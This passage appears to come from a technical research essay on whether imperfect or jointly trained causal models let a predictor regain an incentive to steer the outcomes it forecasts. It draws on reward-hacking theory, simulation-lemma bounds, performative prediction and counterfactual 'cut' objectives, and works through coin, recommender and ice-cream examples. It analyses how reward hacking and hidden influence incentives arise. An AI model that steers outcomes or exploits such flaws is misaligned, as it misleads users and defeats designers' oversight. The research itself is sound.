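- If they point in opposite directions, any step that follows the model's gradient does the same.
- If they point in the same direction at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

Even a small angle between the real gradient and the model's is enough to produce a misranked pair of policies. Suppose the real gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (1, 0.1), which are less than six degrees apart. A small step in the direction (−0.05, 1) changes the real return at a rate of −0.05 and the model's at a rate of +0.05, so the model wrongly ranks the policy after the step above the one before it.

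The hard part of the proof is the case where the gradients always agree. The paper shows that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. The values of such a function in one small region determine its values everywhere, so if the gradients agree throughout one small region, they agree everywhere, and the two models must rank all policies alike.

The resulting theorem applies to any pair of models that is non-trivial, meaning that neither model gives every policy the same return, and non-equivalent, meaning that the two don't rank all policies identically. Any such pair is exploitable on every set of policies that contains an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and all the policies whose probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's.

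The problem remains if we consider only the policies within some margin of the best return, or only the nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets contains an open subset. The paper does not discuss predictors, and its proofs assume finitely many situations and actions. But a predictor that chooses at random among whole percentages fits that framework, with the percentages as its actions.

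### Reward hacking and short lists of policies

The definition is modelled on one for reward hacking, in which a system optimizes an imperfect reward and does badly by the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it gets a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

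Every case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking. If the model misranks a pair of policies, one can construct a wrong reward that misranks the same pair under the true transition model. For the coin, the model's mistake changes the loss, up to a constant, from (q − 0.60)² to (q − 0.675)², so the predictor is in effect minimizing the wrong loss.

The reverse does not hold. If the reward depends only on the policy's action, not on the situation, a wrong reward can favour the wrong action, but a wrong transition model cannot do harm because the return does not depend on where the actions lead.

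The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set there is an imperfect reward that is safe, meaning it ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that the original proof overlooked.) Transition models have no such guarantee. The same paper gives a counterexample with two situations and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both situations, another in neither, and the third in just one. Every possible transition model ranks these three in the same order, so no model can differ in its ranking and still be safe.

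This counterexample is less alarming than it sounds, because any model would pick the right policy from that list. But it does mean that a safe but imperfect model isn't guaranteed to exist, and the paper leaves open when one does.

Still, a short list of policies doesn't by itself protect against the model's errors. The same paper describes a situation that gives a reward at every step, where one action is safe and the other may lead permanently to a situation that gives none. If the model has the two actions swapped, it misranks a list of just two policies. Limiting the coin's predictor to whole percentages doesn't help either, since it can still choose both 0.60 and 0.68.

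### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Many misrankings are too small to matter, so the paper also defines exploitability with a tolerance, ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε according to the model.

To find out when this can't happen, the paper uses the simulation lemma, a standard result that bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model and its return in reality. The bound depends on the model error δ and the effective horizon h. The model error is the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next situations, taken over all situations and actions. If a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10.

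For rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that gets the rewards themselves right, the original lemma limits the gap to h(h − 1)δ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is too pessimistic for long horizons. With δ at 0.01, the original proof in effect lets the model lose 1% of the total probability at every step, so that after 100 steps nothing is left on which model and reality agree. In fact each step can remove only 1% of the agreement that remains, and after 100 steps about 37% is still there. The corrected limit is

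B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ),

and Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly.

If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most B, the policy that is best in the model can be worse in reality than the truly best policy by at most 2B. This is because the model may underrate the truly best policy by up to B and overrate the policy it ranks highest by up to B.

The tolerance result follows in a few lines. If a pair is misranked by more than ε on both sides, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. That is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

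H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 11 for a model error of 0.01 and 101 for a model error of 0.0001. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The table gives B, the largest misranking that remains possible, for both models.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Largest misranking, δ = 0.01 | Largest misranking, δ = 0.0001 |
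|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 1 |

At an effective horizon of 2, the formula simplifies to 2δ/(1 + δ). So when a predictor's answer affects the outcome through a single reaction, a small model error can cause only a small misranking.

The limit is a worst case, and actual misrankings can be much smaller. The paper compares the two for several pairs of models at an effective horizon of 10, using policies with a single adjustable probability. In one pair, where the model was very poor (δ = 0.81), the limit was 8.79 but the largest actual misranking was 0.66. In another (δ = 0.64), the limit was 8.52 and the largest actual misranking was 4.35.

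A more serious difficulty for predictors is that δ covers every situation and action, including those that never occur in the record. In the range of published answers, the coin's mistaken model is off by at most 0.005. Using that figure for δ would imply that no misranking at an effective horizon of 2 could exceed 0.01. But the counterfactual loss depends on an unread answer, for which the model is off by 0.075 and the limit is 0.14.

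The coin's worst misranking is between answers of 0.275 and 1.00. In reality, 0.275 has the lower expected loss by 0.054, but in the model, 1.00 has the lower loss by the same amount. The discount at this horizon would halve each difference to 0.027, still well above 0.01. The safe horizon is therefore a guide to how error and foresight trade off, but people can use it to certify a predictor only if they can bound the model's error in the unread case.

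### From a misranked pair to a bad choice

The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that optimization will find it or that the misranking is large enough to matter. In the earlier example, the real gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (1, 0.1). An optimizer that follows the model's gradient raises the real return by 1 for every 1.01 that the model predicts. Some directions would raise the predicted return while lowering the real one, but the optimizer isn't following one at this point.

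Training is more likely to exploit the model's errors later on, once no remaining changes lower both the computed loss and the true counterfactual loss. Suppose training moves the coin's predictor from 0.50 towards 0.675, the prediction that minimizes the computed loss. Both losses fall until the predictor reaches 0.60. After that, the computed loss keeps falling while the true loss rises. If the predictor instead starts at 0.75 and moves down to 0.675, both losses fall all the way.

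Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in reward hacking, sometimes with a sudden collapse in the true reward. They also stress that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. One reason hacking doesn't always occur is that the definition of hackability is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour that is excellent in reality but scores badly on the proxy. A system that optimizes the proxy is unlikely to discover such behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

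Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the coin predictor's past answers, between 0.70 and 0.80, the mistaken model is not hackable. The answer with the lowest loss under that model, 0.675, has a true counterfactual loss about 0.006 above the minimum, while the past answers were between 0.01 and 0.04 above it.

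## Does a wrong model bring back the incentive to influence, or only give wrong answers?

The mistaken model of the coin makes the predictor answer 0.675 instead of 0.60, but it doesn't give the predictor a reason to influence the outcome. The model puts the chance of heads at 0.675 whatever the predictor answers, so the predictor can lower its computed loss only by moving its answer towards that number. A wrong model restores the incentive to influence if the error is somewhere that lets the computed outcome change with the answer.

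### From policies to answering rules

The comparison with reinforcement learning works term by term.

| Model-based reinforcement learning | Predictor with a counterfactual loss |
|---|---|
| Policy, which selects an action in each situation | Answering rule, which selects an answer to each question |
| Learned simulator | Causal model |
| Imagined rollout | Computed outcome under the default answer |
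| Return | Minus the counterfactual loss |

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes a related comparison for predictors scored on real outcomes. An action is the choice of which predictor to deploy, and people react to each one as if it were the first, so the problem resembles a series of separate one-step choices more than a multi-step game. This helps predictors, because a learned model's errors build up with every simulated step.

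But the horizon is sometimes long. The survey also covers a version with memory, in which people adapt gradually. Traffic settles within hours of a new route recommendation, but loan applicants may take years to work out how a bank's model treats them. A forecast of loan defaults that allows for this adaptation needs a long rollout.

The other difference is a disadvantage for predictors. Putting a policy to real use can reveal that it relies on a wrong model, as happened with the vanishing fireballs. But once a predictor's answer is published, no one can observe what would have happened without it.

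### How much a wrong model can cost

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) studies what happens when designers choose a predictor using a wrong model of its influence. The designers first deploy randomly chosen predictors and record the outcomes. They then fit a simple model of how outcomes respond to predictors and compute which predictor has the lowest loss in that model.

Their theorem says that the excess loss (the chosen predictor's real loss minus the best predictor's) is at most twice the sum of two errors. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all candidate predictors, between the real loss and the loss in the best-fitting model. It remains even with unlimited data. The statistical error is the largest such gap between the best-fitting model and the model fitted to the data at hand. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the 2B bound for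 policies.

A wrong model can still be useful because its statistical error shrinks quickly, under suitable conditions roughly as n^(−1/2) for n observations. Lin and Zrnic compare this with a method that uses no model, whose guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/(d+1)) for a predictor with d parameters. With nine parameters, cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as much data with a model and ten billion times as much without one.

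One of the paper's examples is also a coin. Its chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, but the model allows only a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. If the designers fit the model using forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, β comes out as μ + 0.75η. With μ and η both at 0.1, the best forecast is 0.6346 according to the model and 0.6340 in reality. The theorem's upper bound on the excess loss is 0.05, but the actual excess is about 0.0000002. The bound is so loose here because the model's error is largest at a forecast of 1, which is far from both of these best forecasts.

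Lin and Zrnic measure the loss after influence, so in their setting a predictor is meant to steer the outcome if that lowers the loss. Their inequality carries over to a counterfactual loss only by analogy, although the argument behind it works for any loss estimated with a model. For the coin with the baseline of 0.60, the mistaken model's estimate of the counterfactual loss is off by at most 0.075, so the bound on the excess loss is twice that, 0.15. The actual excess is about 0.006.

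The guarantee about data does not carry over to a counterfactual loss. Lin and Zrnic observe outcomes under the conditions in which they score the predictor, while a counterfactual loss depends on a condition missing from the record. Suppose we fit a straight line to the record of the coin's past answers and tosses, then extend it to an answer of zero, which affects this coin the same way silence does. An estimate at zero with a standard error of two percentage points needs about 2,200 tosses if past answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but about 317,000 if they were spread between 0.70 and 0.80.

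More data does not reduce the misspecification error. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, extend the method to several predictors and derive how its estimates vary from sample to sample. The estimates cluster around the best-fitting model's optimum, which may differ from the real one, so a narrow confidence interval is not evidence that the model is right.

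Lin and Zrnic's simulations show the same limit. The excess loss fell quickly towards zero when the model had the right form, but levelled off above zero when the true response had a quadratic term that the model lacked. Model-free search improved slowly, and naive retraining soon got stuck at a worse value. The size of the misspecification error for real readers is unknown. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, nobody appears to have collected a real-world dataset on how outcomes change as people deploy different predictors.

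### When only the baseline is wrong

An outcome's baseline is its chance of happening under the default answer. If the cut removes all influence from the computed outcome, the best answer to a yes-or-no question is the model's baseline, b. If the true baseline is p, the excess counterfactual loss is (b − p)².

If the cut is intact and the loss cannot change the model, training the predictor harder only moves its answer closer to b. Only the model's error at the default answer enters the loss, so the predictor cannot choose among errors. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a stronger search can find more of the model's errors.

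A wrong baseline can still do damage when designers refit the model to outcomes that the predictor has influenced. Suppose the model of the coin leaves out the predictor's influence. Records from before anyone published forecasts give a baseline of 0.60. Once the predictor publishes 0.60, heads come up more often, and the designers attribute the increase to the coin itself. Repeated refitting moves the baseline from 0.60 to 0.72, then to 0.744, and on towards 0.75, just as plain retraining would.

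Meanwhile, refitting appears to improve the model if we check only whether published forecasts come true. The gap between the published answer and the observed frequency of heads shrinks from 12 percentage points in the first round to 2.4 in the second and about 0.5 in the third. But the error in the counterfactual answer grows from zero to 15 points.

The final answer is self-fulfilling, but the predictor never chooses an answer for its effect on the outcome. In each round it gives exactly the answer its model implies. A predictor that did choose answers for their effect would go on to 0.833, which overstates the chance of heads even according to its own model.

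Modeling influence helps only if the assumed strength is about right. Suppose the designers assume a fixed strength s, subtract s times the published answer from the observed frequency, and use the result as the next baseline. The answers then converge to 0.6/(0.8 + s).

| Assumed strength of influence | Final answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | +0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | +0.067 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.600 | 0 |
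| 0.3 | 0.545 | −0.055 |

In every row, the model eventually predicts the frequency of heads among published answers perfectly. Once the answers converge, the new data all come from one value of q, so they contain no information about the strength of influence.

Self-defeating forecasts drift too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of dropping out without help, and a forecast of r lowers the chance to 0.5 − 0.4r. If the designers keep refitting a model that leaves out the help, its forecasts go from 50% to 30%, 38% and 34.8%, and settle near 36%. The school then gives less help than it would after a forecast of 50%, so the student's actual risk is 36% instead of 30%, even though nothing in the predictor's loss rewarded this result.

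When several answers are self-fulfilling, a small initial error can determine which one the predictor reaches. In Heitzig's founder example, the answers 0.1 and 0.9 are stable and 0.8 is unstable. If investors respond more favourably to higher forecasts, a refitted predictor that starts at 0.79 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.81 drifts up to 0.9. The predictor has no incentive to choose either answer, but the difference still matters to the founder.

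### Ice cream, and users whose tastes drift

Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers will sometimes estimate the protected variables badly, but argue that even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive to control those variables, because the cut works whatever values the designers put in. They judge incentives relative to the model in which the agent is optimal. The coin example supports their argument if the error is confined to the baseline.

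Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the protected variable. An ordinary agent pushes the person out of the way and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues' agent plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing them gains it nothing.

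The table also gives a corrected return, which subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never see it.

| Agent | Return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| With the cut | 1 | 1 |
| With the cut, and a 10% chance of a random action at each step | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short way, because the person is already in the river. The two returns imply that this happens in about one run in twenty. The cut removes the incentive to barge, but the agent still benefits when it barges by accident.

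If the designers in this example set the wrong baseline and fix the person's position as "in the river", the agent's model gives the short way a reward of 10. The agent therefore keeps trying the short way and running into the person. It gets no ice cream, but it has no incentive to barge, because barging achieves nothing in the model, so it never does.

The second simulation, from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), models a recommender system. A population of neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user for 2,000 steps. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more active. The networks learn from clicks by gradient descent. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst, which can favour networks that have made their users more predictable.

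Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to select which networks survive. They tested three versions, computing the score with users' tastes frozen at their starting values, drifting as they would under random recommendations, or following a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more popular. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The version based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the two cruder ones.

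These results support the claim about inaccurate estimates. The baseline that assumed frozen tastes was wrong, since every recommendation in the simulation changes tastes, yet it worked about as well as the others. But Farquhar and colleagues knew the rules of their simulation, so they could put the cut in the right place. They tested bad baselines only with a well-placed cut.

Tastes also drifted when the networks had no incentive to change them, even under completely random recommendations. Accurate recommendations changed tastes faster, because an accurate network repeatedly shows a user the same topic. Krueger and colleagues had tried to remove the incentive by moving networks between groups of users, so that a network would not benefit from its own influence. This worked in their simple tests but not well for recommendations. In Farquhar and colleagues' runs, moving the networks reduced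 drift at first, while it slowed learning, but later increased drift by making the networks more accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the cut safe only for what they call stable variables, which unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm. They offer no way to prove that a variable is stable, and readers' reactions to a forecast may well be unstable.

### A path that the cut misses

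The claim fails when influence reaches the computed outcome by a path that the cut does not cover. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule that ties incentives to directed paths, but the rule can give a wrong answer if the graph is wrong. The paper gives two diagrams of the same situation that agree on the data under every policy, so data alone cannot show which is right. One diagram omits an arrow from a variable to the utility and therefore shows no incentive to control that variable, although there is one.

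Suppose all the influence on the coin runs through what readers tell each other, and the cut removes this path. The model also includes a path through a betting market, which has no actual effect on the coin, and the cut leaves that path in place. If the market always moves with the readers' talk, any division of the total influence of 0.2 between the two paths fits the record equally well. A model that assigns some of this influence to the market misroutes it, so the cut removes too little.

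If the model assigns the market a strength of r, it computes the chance of heads as 0.6 + rq, and the loss is lowest at q = (1.2 − r)/(2 − 4r).

| Influence credited to the market | Best answer by computed loss | Computed chance of heads | Excess counterfactual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.639 | 0.632 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.688 | 0.669 | 0.008 |
| 0.15 | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.023 |
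| 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.054 |

In every row below the first, the predictor overstates even the model's chance of heads. This is steering, and it grows with the share of influence that escapes the cut. Small misrouting restores only a small incentive. For example, when r is 0.05, the answer is less than one percentage point above the computed chance. Everitt and colleagues' criterion cannot show how strong an incentive is, because a graph shows only which incentives are possible.

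Lin and Zrnic analyse a related mistake, in which the model omits one of the features through which a predictor changes outcomes. If the features vary independently during exploration, the model still gets the effects of the remaining features right, and the error is limited to the missing effect. In records of ordinary use, the features may move together, and the model's estimates for the remaining features then wrongly include the missing effect.

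The data can also reintroduce an omitted path. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model of those clicks must not already include the effect of posts the user has read.

An example in Holtman's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) helps quantify this. A recommender selects five posts and shows them to a user one at a time, stopping when the user doesn't click. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40% of the time, but reading it makes them click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. A recommender that assumes users' opinions don't change expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda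 posts, so it selects cats.

Now suppose the designers learn the click rates from logs of users who saw panda sequences. For every 100 users, the site made 260 suggestions and got 200 clicks, a rate of 77%. The model attributes this rate to users' original opinions, and the recommender selects pandas. According to its graph, the recommender has no incentive to change anyone's opinion, but it behaves as if it had one.

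Carey and colleagues suggested training the click model on users who each see only one post. Holtman replies that this would severely limit the data, and that it is hard to tell a user's original opinions from influenced ones in click records. The same difficulty arises when training predictors on unread answers, which can't influence the outcomes they predict but are scarce.

The training method also affects the predictor's answer. Suppose the designers compute the coin's baseline from betting odds recorded after publication, unaware that the answer moves these odds. The computed baseline is then 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the answer, although the model contains no link between them. If training treats each recorded baseline as a fixed number and moves the answer towards it, the answer settles at 0.75. If the designers instead run many predictors and keep those with the lowest losses, the winner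 answers 0.833. Selection favours predictors that exploit any real effect of the answer on the score, whether or not the graph includes it. Krueger and colleagues likewise warn that changing the learning algorithm can reveal a previously hidden incentive.

This limits what one can conclude from Farquhar and colleagues' argument. An agent optimized entirely inside a model that omits the path has no incentive to use it. But if the agent's score includes real measurements that it has influenced, those measurements also shape its behaviour. To check that the values put in for the protected variables are independent of the action, designers need to know the real causal structure, and they lack that knowledge when they have missed a path.

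Armstrong and Gorman raise a further objection that applies even if the designers know every causal path. They imagine a mobile game in which an AI system selects opponents so that players will spend more. It can match a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive sword, and the player will wrongly conclude that the sword decided the match. The designers try to prevent this by computing purchases as if players had kept their original opinions of the items. But the match also teaches players about the game, and this can still affect the computed purchases. If what players learn is correlated with their new opinions of the items, a system that selects opponents for what they teach players can end up acting as if it were manipulating those opinions.

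The same can happen with the coin. Suppose half of the influence runs through the market, and the designers deliberately leave that path in place. The predictor raises its answer to 0.688 because of the market path. That answer also affects the readers' talk, so the real chance of heads is 0.738, compared with 0.669 in the model.

In their reply, the original researchers agreed that a variable without a control incentive is not safe from influence. They had already begun to call the incentive an *instrumental* control incentive, to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than they did. Holtman thought that designers could cut the additional paths too, but that each cut would leave the system less able to do its job. A predictor whose only task is to state the baseline loses little this way, so cutting every known path is the obvious choice.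 The loss matters more when users want a forecast that includes some of the reactions to it.

### Mistaking an answer for evidence

A predictor can go wrong in a similar way even when its answers have no influence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Shaking the foundations*, using a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

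The model works well for predicting the expert. If the expert opens box 1, the prize is certainly in it. But suppose a system uses the model to select a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. The model then gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in that box, when the correct probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location only because the expert knew where it was, so the same inference fails for a random choice.

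The remedy is to treat the system's choice as an intervention, which removes the arrows into the choice, so the choice is no evidence about earlier causes. This again requires the right causal graph, because if opening a box did determine its contents, certainty about them would be justified.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert played the best one 60% of the time. They had a model of the expert play 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In one run it played the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and had largely settled on the best arm by the end. They show only three runs of each kind, but the cause is clear from the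 mathematics.

Forecasting records can have the same flaw, because past forecasters often knew things that nobody wrote down. Suppose two equally common types of coin land heads 90% and 30% of the time. Past forecasters could tell them apart and always answered 0.90 or 0.30. The predictor can't tell them apart, and no forecast affects any toss, so its best answer is 0.60, with an expected loss of 0.24.

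In the record, however, coins that received an answer of 0.90 landed heads 90% of the time. If the predictor treats its own answer as the same kind of evidence, it computes a loss of only 0.09 for answering 0.90, compared with 0.21 for answering 0.30. It therefore answers 0.90 for every coin, and its real expected loss is 0.33. Like a steering predictor, it prefers an answer because that answer appears to make the outcome more predictable, but its answers don't influence how the coins land.

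The cut does not reliably fix this, because it removes only the effects of an answer, and the association in the record is not an effect. If the designers mistake that association for influence, their model will show the chance of heads rising one for one with the answer. Setting the answer to zero to remove this supposed influence then gives every coin a baseline chance of heads of zero. The predictor has no reason to steer the outcome, but its answer is absurd.

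The graphical test for incentives also misses the problem. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that their causal diagrams assume an agent that reasons about the effects of its decisions, so no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes. They add that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on how the world is.

Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because the hidden knowledge affects all of them. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act correctly from such records alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the experts knew. The problem can also get worse if a language model's own text enters its later training data, because training on that text as if people had written it reinforces the model's earlier mistakes.

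They expect the effect to be negligible when the system can observe most of what the experts knew. A predictor that can examine each coin and identify its type learns nothing more from the old forecasts, so it has no reason to treat its own answer as a clue.

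## Can joint training push the model to misroute influence?

Designers might train the causal model and the predictor jointly on the same loss, especially if both are parts of one neural network. The loss can then fall either because the predictor's answer improves or because the causal model changes. Joint training can therefore make the causal model wrong in whatever direction lowers the loss, unlike the accidental errors considered so far. No one appears to have trained a predictor and its causal model jointly on a counterfactual loss, so the evidence consists of calculations and of parallels in reinforcement learning and in classifiers built on named concepts.

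### A split that the record leaves open

Suppose again that the answer influences the coin only through its readers, and that the cut removes this path. The model also contains a path through a computer program that automatically receives every recorded answer. The cut leaves this path in place, but the program has no real effect on the coin. Let k be the strength the model assigns to the program's path (r in the betting-market example). The model assigns the rest, 0.2 − k, to the readers' path.

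If people read every recorded answer, the data fix the total influence but not the split, as with the betting market. The counterfactual loss does depend on the split. With the readers' path cut, the model computes the chance of heads as 0.6 + kq, which gives an expected loss of

0.6 − (1.2 − k)q + (1 − 2k)q².

At the best answer, which is (1.2 − k)/(2 − 4k) as before, the loss is 0.6 − (1.2 − k)²/(4(1 − 2k)).

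| k | Best answer by computed loss | Computed loss | True counterfactual loss | Slope of computed loss in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.240 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.222 | 0.248 | −0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.183 | 0.294 | −0.56 |

Suppose training starts from the correct model and the correct answer. The slope of the computed loss in k is q(1 − 2q), or −0.12 at q = 0.60, so gradient descent raises k. Nothing in the record counteracts this. As k rises, the best answer rises too, and the slope gets steeper. k stops rising only at 0.2, where the model assigns no influence to the path that the cut removes, and the predictor answers 0.833, as it would without a cut. (If the model allowed readers a negative influence, k could rise further.) Giving the counterfactual loss a small weight slows this process but does not change where it ends.

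The direction in which training pushes k depends on the answer. For a coin with a baseline of 0.40, the slope is +0.08, so training would lower k below zero if the model allowed it, and raise the readers' share to compensate. Either change makes the computed outcome more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. If the model uses a single k for both coins, the two slopes partly cancel, leaving an average of −0.02. They need not cancel in a neural network that can represent a different split for every question.

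If past answers cover only a narrow range, the model can make another error even when the cut covers every path. Suppose all past answers lie between 0.70 and 0.80. A model with a baseline of 0.90 and an influence of −0.2 is off by at most two percentage points in this range, yet its computed loss is 0.09 instead of 0.24. Joint training moves the model towards such errors. If the past answers are spread evenly over the range, and the fit to the data is an average log-likelihood with weight 1, then a weight of 0.004 on the counterfactual loss is enough to push the baseline to 1, and the predictor would report that heads is certain. If the model were fixed, the predictor would at least be unable to choose among baseline errors.

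### How much unread answers help

Unread answers let the data constrain k. If the program's path were real, it would still work when nobody reads the answer, so a model with a positive k predicts more heads after a high unread answer than after a low one. In reality, the coin lands heads 60% of the time whatever the unread answer is.

Suppose unread answers make up a fraction f of the record and were all 0.60, and hold the model's baseline at 0.6. For these answers, the model expects heads with probability 0.6 + 0.6k. Under log-likelihood, this misfit costs about 0.75k² per unread answer, or 0.75fk² averaged over the whole record. A counterfactual loss with weight λ rewards the same error by about 0.12λk. The two balance at

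k ≈ 0.08λ/f,

up to the limit of 0.2. If the designers measure the fit by squared error instead, k settles at about twice that value, 0.17λ/f.

The formula is accurate only for small k because it doesn't account for how a rising answer steepens the slope. The third column of the table includes this effect.

| λ/f | k by the formula | k when the answer adjusts too | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.606 |
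| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.622 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.678 |
| 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.200 | 0.833 |

Between the last two rows, the two loss terms stop balancing and k goes to its limit. If one answer in a hundred stays unread, a weight of 0.007 on the counterfactual loss is enough to cause this. Collecting more data with the same share of unread answers doesn't help, since both terms are averages. Increasing that share or reducing the weight helps.

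Unread answers also can't test each path separately. The betting market from the previous section receives only published answers, so hiding an answer blocks both the market's path and the readers' path. The record then confirms the baseline of 0.60 but doesn't constrain k any further. Measuring k would require showing answers to the market but not to the readers.

### Optimistic models in reinforcement learning

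Reinforcement learning offers a close parallel, because several methods train the model and the policy on one objective. The effect of this joint training is clearest in control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. As Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, one assumes that the agent has succeeded, where success is more probable the higher the reward, and then infers which actions it took.

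If the environment involves chance, this inference also changes the agent's beliefs about chance. Suppose an action leads to a situation worth 10 1% of the time and to one worth 0 otherwise, for an average value of 0.1. Under exact inference, its value is log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰), or about 5.4, because the rare outcome dominates the sum. Given success, the rare outcome has a probability of 99.6%. As Levine puts it, the agent "assumes that it can influence the dynamics to a limited extent", so it takes risks that would be foolish in reality. Levine's remedy is to freeze the dynamics at their true values and optimize only the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

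Joint training of a predictor has the same structure. It searches for an answer and a causal model that together give a low loss, when only the answer is supposed to vary.

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, deliberately let the learned dynamics depart from the true ones. Their method, VMBPO, learns a policy and a model that together maximize the return, minus a penalty for that departure. They prove that the best model multiplies the true probability of each next situation by the exponential of its value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the same tilt as in the example above. They saw a shared objective as a way to counter model bias. In their tests on simulated control tasks, VMBPO learned from less data than a version that did not use the model in this way.

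*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) shows that VMBPO's objective is risk-seeking. To a first approximation, the objective equals the expected return plus a multiple of its variance, so it overstates the policy's expected return. In one test problem, an agent can stay in a calm state or move to one that gives slightly more reward but where wind blows it out half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and got a lower return.

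Their own method also trains the model and the policy on one objective, and its optimal model is optimistic too. It gives each course of events a probability proportional to the true probability times the return. But the objective contains a correction, log(p/q), that lowers the score of transitions the model makes too likely. Here p is the true probability of a transition and q is the model's.

Suppose two outcomes are equally likely in reality, with returns of 1 and 3. The optimal model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so the average return in the model is 2.5 instead of 2. The objective is the model's average of log(return) + log(p/q):

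¼(log 1 + log 2) + ¾(log 3 + log ⅔) = log 2.

This is the logarithm of the true average return, so the correction exactly cancels the optimism. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any model and policy, their objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. A jointly trained model can therefore be wrong without making the objective overstate the policy's value.

The guarantee requires knowing p/q. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, and the proof holds only if the classifier is optimal. For the coin, the classifier would have to compare simulated unread tosses with real ones, but if people read every answer, there are no real unread tosses. Trained on read answers alone, even an optimal classifier would find no difference between the record and a model with k at 0.2, because they agree on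 every case in the record. The correction would then be zero, so it wouldn't prevent k from rising.

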